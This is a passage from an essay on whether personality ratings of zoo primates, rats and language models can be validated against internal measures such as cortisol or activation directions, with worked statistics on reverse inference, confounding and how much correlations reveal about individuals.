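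*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a related comparison for preferences passed from teacher to student. It computes one vector from the teacher's prompt and another that makes a model express a target trait, then measures how similar the two are and whether adding the teacher's vector to the student promotes the target trait. Comparing the vectors for rated traits in a similar way could show in advance which traits are hardest to tell apart. If the vectors for kindness and patience were almost identical, it would be unsurprising if both predicted ratings of kindness.

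This check needs more models than the main test. Suppose readings for the kindness direction correlate at 0.22 with kindness ratings, while readings for the honesty direction are uncorrelated with both the ratings and the kindness readings. Detecting the difference between the two directions' correlations with the ratings would take about 310 independent models. If honesty readings instead correlated at 0.50 with kindness readings and at 0.11 with kindness ratings, it would take more than 600. A study of 155 models could therefore provide good evidence that a direction predicts kindness ratings without showing whether it measures kindness specifically or just niceness in general.

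## What would remain unproved even if ratings and internal measures agreed?

If several teams ran large studies of marmosets and language models, and the ratings agreed with the internal measures every time, nobody could dismiss the ratings as noise. But even repeated agreement would not settle other things people usually want to know from a rating, such as whether a "sociable" marmoset is sociable or just restless, whether a particular chatbot will be kind, and perhaps whether an animal or model that seems distressed feels distress.

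### Naming a trait from a marker that other traits share

Marmosets that keepers rated as more sociable had more cortisol in their hair. But a marmoset that plays with its companions all day is active as well as sociable, and cortisol makes energy available for activity of any kind. Its relation to social contact also depends on the kind of contact. *The epigenetic impacts of social stress* reports that when one male primate challenges another for dominance, both have an acute stress response. Friendly contact can lower cortisol, according to *Cooperation with closely bonded individuals reduces cortisol levels in long-tailed macaques*. We therefore can't use a correlation with cortisol to decide whether to call the marmosets' trait "sociable" or "active".

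Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), calls this kind of reasoning reverse inference. Researchers know from earlier studies that a brain region is active during some mental process, see activity there in a new study, and conclude that the process must be taking place. In one of his examples, researchers saw more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, when rats suckled their pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding. Logicians call this fallacy affirming the consequent. It is like concluding from a wet street that it has rained, when someone may have washed the street.

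Reverse inference can still provide some evidence, and Poldrack estimated how much. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in part of Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe associated with speech. The region was active in 19 per cent of the comparisons that involved language and 8 per cent of those that did not. If we think there is an even chance that a task involves language, activity there should raise our estimate to 69 per cent. This multiplies the odds by 2.3, and by a common convention a factor below 3 is weak evidence.

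The strength of a reverse inference depends on how selective the marker is. If only sociable animals had high cortisol, high cortisol would be an excellent sign of sociability. Some researchers took Poldrack's argument to mean that every reverse inference is invalid, but *When fixing problems kills personal development* calls that too pessimistic, and I agree.

An invented example shows what happens when a marker is not selective. Suppose we think it equally likely that keepers' Sociability scores measure sociability or general activity. A positive correlation with cortisol has an 80 per cent chance of existing in the first case and a 60 per cent chance in the second. If researchers establish the correlation, the probability that the scores measure sociability becomes

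(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57.

Further replications would leave it at 0.57. Once everyone accepts that the correlation is real, both interpretations predict that it will appear again.

Researchers would make more progress with a measurement for which the two interpretations predict different results. They could fit the marmosets with movement recorders, for instance. Suppose recorded activity correlated at 0.60 with both the Sociability scores and cortisol. Among equally active marmosets, the correlation of 0.43 between the scores and cortisol would then fall to

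(0.43 − 0.60 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.60²) = 0.11.

"Active" would then look like the better name. But moving around may be part of how marmosets socialise, so this adjustment could also remove some of the sociability.

A result from a language model shows how easily researchers could misname an internal measure. When Martorell and Bianchi asked Llama 3.1 8B how happy it was, its rating had a relation of 0.77 with the reading along the interest direction, taken just before it answered, but only 0.10 with the reading along the happiness direction. If someone had mislabelled the interest direction "happiness", the result would have looked like strong evidence that the model's happiness ratings were valid.

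### One rating with several causes

A trait can have a sensible name and a reliable correlate without being a single thing. McNaughton and Lages (2024), in *Non-human contributions to personality neuroscience*, describe two lines of rats that researchers have bred since 2008, one for freezing a lot in a place associated with danger and the other for freezing very little. Rats from the high-freezing line have more corticosterone, the rodent counterpart of cortisol, and freeze less when given anti-anxiety drugs. Rats from the low-freezing line seem to freeze little because of changes in the dopamine system rather than low anxiety, so the two ends of the freezing scale appear to have different causes.

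Keepers' ratings could combine causes in the same way. In another invented example, a "bold" score depends equally on fearlessness and curiosity, which are uncorrelated. A hormone that correlates at 0.61 with fearlessness and not at all with curiosity would correlate with boldness at 0.61 / √2, or 0.43. Even if this correlation replicated perfectly, half of what makes an animal seem bold would have nothing to do with the hormone. Two animals that a keeper ought to treat differently could also have the same score, one because it is fearless and the other because it is very curious despite being timid.

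Conversely, one cause can affect several traits. Breeders selected a strain of rats only for high blood pressure, and the rats also turned out to be impulsive and inattentive. In a colony that mixed this strain with ordinary rats, blood pressure would probably correlate with ratings of both traits. That wouldn't show that blood pressure makes rats impulsive, or that impulsivity and inattention are one trait. McNaughton and Lages give a human parallel in anxiety and irritable bowel syndrome. Genetic analyses suggest that the two share causes and that neither causes the other.

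The qualities that make up a trait may occur together only in a particular population. Weiss has argued that the parts of great ape Dominance separated during human evolution and now belong to several of the Big Five traits. Traits could separate much faster in language models. If developers reward their assistants for being both polite and honest, nearly every assistant that researchers study will have both qualities or lack both. A "good character" rating would then seem to measure a single trait, but this would change if a developer trained a model only to be polite.

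An internal correlate of a rating may not concern personality. McNaughton and Lages quote Adolphs and Xu's argument that a lasting difference in running speed, or a limp, needs no psychological explanation. A chimpanzee that keepers rate as "lazy" might have arthritis, and a blood test for inflammation would then closely match the rating.

### What a correlation of 0.43 reveals about one animal

Researchers calculate a correlation for a group, but a keeper has to make decisions about one animal. In a hypothetical population, ratings and cortisol both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.43, and the ratings have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If we know nothing about an animal, we can be 95 per cent confident its rating is between 30 and 70.

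Now suppose its cortisol is one standard deviation above average. Its expected rating rises to 50 + 0.43 × 10 = 54.3. The standard deviation of the ratings of animals with this much cortisol is

10 × √(1 − 0.43²) = 9.0,

so the 95 per cent range becomes 37 to 72. The laboratory test has narrowed it from about 39 points to 35. The animal still has about a one in three chance of being rated less sociable than average.

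The table shows how strong a correlation must be to be much use for judging individuals. The last column gives the chance that, of two subjects picked at random, the one with the higher internal reading also has the higher rating. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Correlation | Reduction in the 95 per cent range | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 2% | 57% |
| 0.43 | 10% | 64% |
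| 0.70 | 29% | 75% |
| 0.90 | 56% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 69% | 90% |

Across animal studies, behaviour and internal states typically correlate at 0.22, which is almost useless for judging one animal. Even with a correlation of 0.70, the range of likely values for that animal is more than two thirds as wide as it would be without the test.

Safety tests of language models would have the same problem. Suppose an auditor measures 1,000 variants of a model along a cruelty direction and rejects the 100 with the highest readings. If the readings correlate at 0.43 with careful ratings of cruelty, about 72 of the 100 variants that raters consider most cruel would still pass.

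The same correlation is more useful for comparing groups, because individual differences partly average out. If two groups of 50 animals differed by one standard deviation in average cortisol, we would expect their average ratings to differ by 4.3 points, give or take about 3.5. A zoo could reasonably use the correlation to compare two colonies, as long as nothing else that affects the ratings differed between them.

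A relation across a group may also not describe how individual members change. McNaughton and Lages mention a study of fish in which the relations between behaviours were stable in the population but not within individuals.

### Which way does the cause run?

An animal's temperament and hormones could each affect the other. Keepers could also affect the hormones. If they handle the monkeys they consider friendly more often than the others, and handling changes cortisol, cortisol levels will come to match the ratings, even if the laboratory testing the samples has never seen those ratings.

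Social rank may affect measures of both personality and hormones. *Dominance rank causally affects personality and glucocorticoid regulation in female rhesus macaques* (Kohn, Snyder-Mackler and colleagues, 2016) reports that changing the ranks of 45 females affected both. But cortisol may also help determine rank. *Repeatability of endocrine traits and dominance rank in female guinea pigs* describes a proposal that a strong cortisol response triggers the aggression an animal needs to reach a high rank. Experiments with trout and mice bred for different cortisol responses conflict with this proposal.

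Early housing is another possible common cause. *Associations between early life experience, chronic HPA axis activity* (Dettmer, Wooddell and colleagues, 2016) examined how early experience and long-term stress-hormone activity related to adult rank in 90 female rhesus monkeys with different upbringings. If a nursery upbringing raised a monkey's cortisol for years and also made her wary, cortisol and wariness would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

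Adjusting for a common cause often removes only part of its effect. Suppose rank correlates at 0.65 with both cortisol and the ratings, and nothing else connects cortisol to the ratings. Rank alone will produce a correlation of 0.42 (0.65 × 0.65) between them. If researchers could measure rank perfectly, adjusting for it would reduce this correlation to zero. But if their measure of rank has a reliability of 0.70, a correlation of 0.18 will remain, which they could easily mistake for a direct link. Rank is hard to measure well. The team that studied cooperation in long-tailed macaques acknowledges that it did not know all the dominance relationships in its groups.

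In a language model, the prompt can play the part of rank. An instruction to be warm may raise the reading along a warmth direction and also make the replies warmer, so ratings of the replies will agree with the readings even if the direction does nothing to produce them. Here researchers have a test that they could not perform on a monkey. They can keep the prompt but cancel its effect along the direction. If u is the direction scaled to length one and s₀ is the average projection without the prompt, they replace each activation h with

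h − (h · u − s₀)u.

The new projection is always s₀, while everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. If the replies lose their warmth, the prompt was working at least partly through this direction. If they stay warm, the prompt can produce warmth in another way, and it also produced the agreement between readings and ratings. The writing could also become incoherent, which would not settle the question.

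### Does the subject feel anything, or know its own trait?

Even if researchers had settled what to call a trait and which way the causation runs, they would not have shown that the subject feels anything. A monkey with high cortisol that keepers rate as fearful may well tend to run away. Most people also assume that it feels afraid, but they base this on monkeys' similarity to humans in brain and ancestry rather than on the correlation between a hormone and a rating.

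This argument from resemblance is much weaker for language models. Perez and Long (2023) point out in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* that a model may behave like a person for very different reasons, such as being trained to imitate human writing. It can describe pain because that writing includes people's descriptions of pain.

Perez and Long nevertheless think self-reports could eventually help with questions of AI welfare, such as whether AI systems have experiences or desires that people ought to take into account. They propose training models to answer many questions about themselves whose answers researchers already know, such as how likely the model is to solve a problem. They hope the model will learn to answer by examining its own internal states, and will keep doing so when asked about pain or desire. During this training, developers would avoid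 rewarding any particular answer about consciousness.

Researchers could then use internal measures to help check the answers, and Perez and Long describe two kinds of evidence. An internal state might be part of the experience that the model reports. Some theories connect suffering with a fall in predicted reward, for instance, so a report of suffering would be more credible if such a fall accompanied it. Or the state might only be something that should be present if the report is true. A model that says it enjoys *The Great Gatsby* should at least have some representation of the characters. Perez and Long accept that the report and the internal measure could both be spurious, but argue that agreement makes each somewhat more credible.

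How much agreement between ratings and internal measures adds to the evidence depends on whether both could be wrong for the same reason. A model that has read thousands of accounts of sadness may produce both a sad self-report and a high reading along a sadness direction without feeling anything. Perez and Long acknowledge that theories of consciousness are too vague to specify what to look for in a model, and that nobody knows which theory is right. The training itself could also create or change the states researchers hope to detect. For the near future, Perez and Long expect internal measures to be most useful for discrediting self-reports, for instance by showing that a model's account of its feelings depends on science fiction it has read.

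Research has made some progress since 2023. Martorell and Bianchi cite experiments in which models sometimes detected concepts that researchers had inserted into their activations, and others in which models predicted their own behaviour better than different models could. But a model can have some access to an internal state and still rate it inaccurately. Martorell and Bianchi note that Anthropic already asks its models to rate their own sentiment in welfare assessments. They also note that earlier comparisons of such ratings with internal readings took the readings only after the question. Because the question itself shifts the readings, agreement at that point is poor evidence about the model's state during the conversation.

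A model may also have a trait that its self-description doesn't reflect. Kocielnik's steering experiments changed gambling and self-description separately, so a model that takes risks could sincerely describe itself as cautious, though it's unclear whether "sincerely" applies to a model. Unreliable reports don't prove that there is nothing to report. Perez and Long imagine a parrot that sometimes says it can feel pain and sometimes says it can't. Its statements aren't evidence either way, but it probably does feel pain.

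### When no internal correlate turns up

A lack of agreement between ratings and internal measures also proves less than it seems to. A rating that predicts an animal's behavior is useful even if no hormone or brain measure correlates with it, because researchers may have measured the wrong thing.

They may have measured it at the wrong moment. If Martorell and Bianchi had taken readings only from the reply before the question, they might have concluded that the models' self-ratings had almost no internal basis. (The readings taken just before the answer may partly reflect the number the model was about to give, so they aren't necessarily the better ones.)

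The measurement may also be too coarse. Poldrack found that activity within a cube of brain 4 millimetres wide raised the odds that a task involved language by a factor of 4.5. Activity within a 40-millimetre cube around the same point raised the odds by a factor of only 1.7. Averaging a language model's activations over a long reply could similarly hide a signal that appears only at the few words where the model makes a choice.

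Or the theory may be wrong about which biology is involved. Anti-anxiety drugs reduce freezing in the high-freezing rats but not in the low-freezing ones. Someone who studied only the biology of anxiety might find nothing to explain why the low-freezing rats freeze so little, even though they do freeze less and pass the tendency on to their offspring. That failure would count against calling them "low in anxiety" but give no reason to doubt the observers who scored their freezing.

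A missing correlate is more damaging when researchers have predicted a specific relation, measured both variables reliably and studied enough subjects. With 1,000 animals and an observed correlation of 0.02 between rated fearfulness and usual cortisol level, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.08. That would rule out cortisol as an important source of the differences keepers see. Whether it should also reduce confidence in the ratings depends on how well they predict behaviour. The Texas chimpanzee ratings were not related as expected to behaviour, health or cortisol, so little else supported them. But if keepers' fearfulness ratings reliably predicted which of the 1,000 animals would run from a stranger, it would be sensible to keep the ratings and look for a different explanation of the fear.
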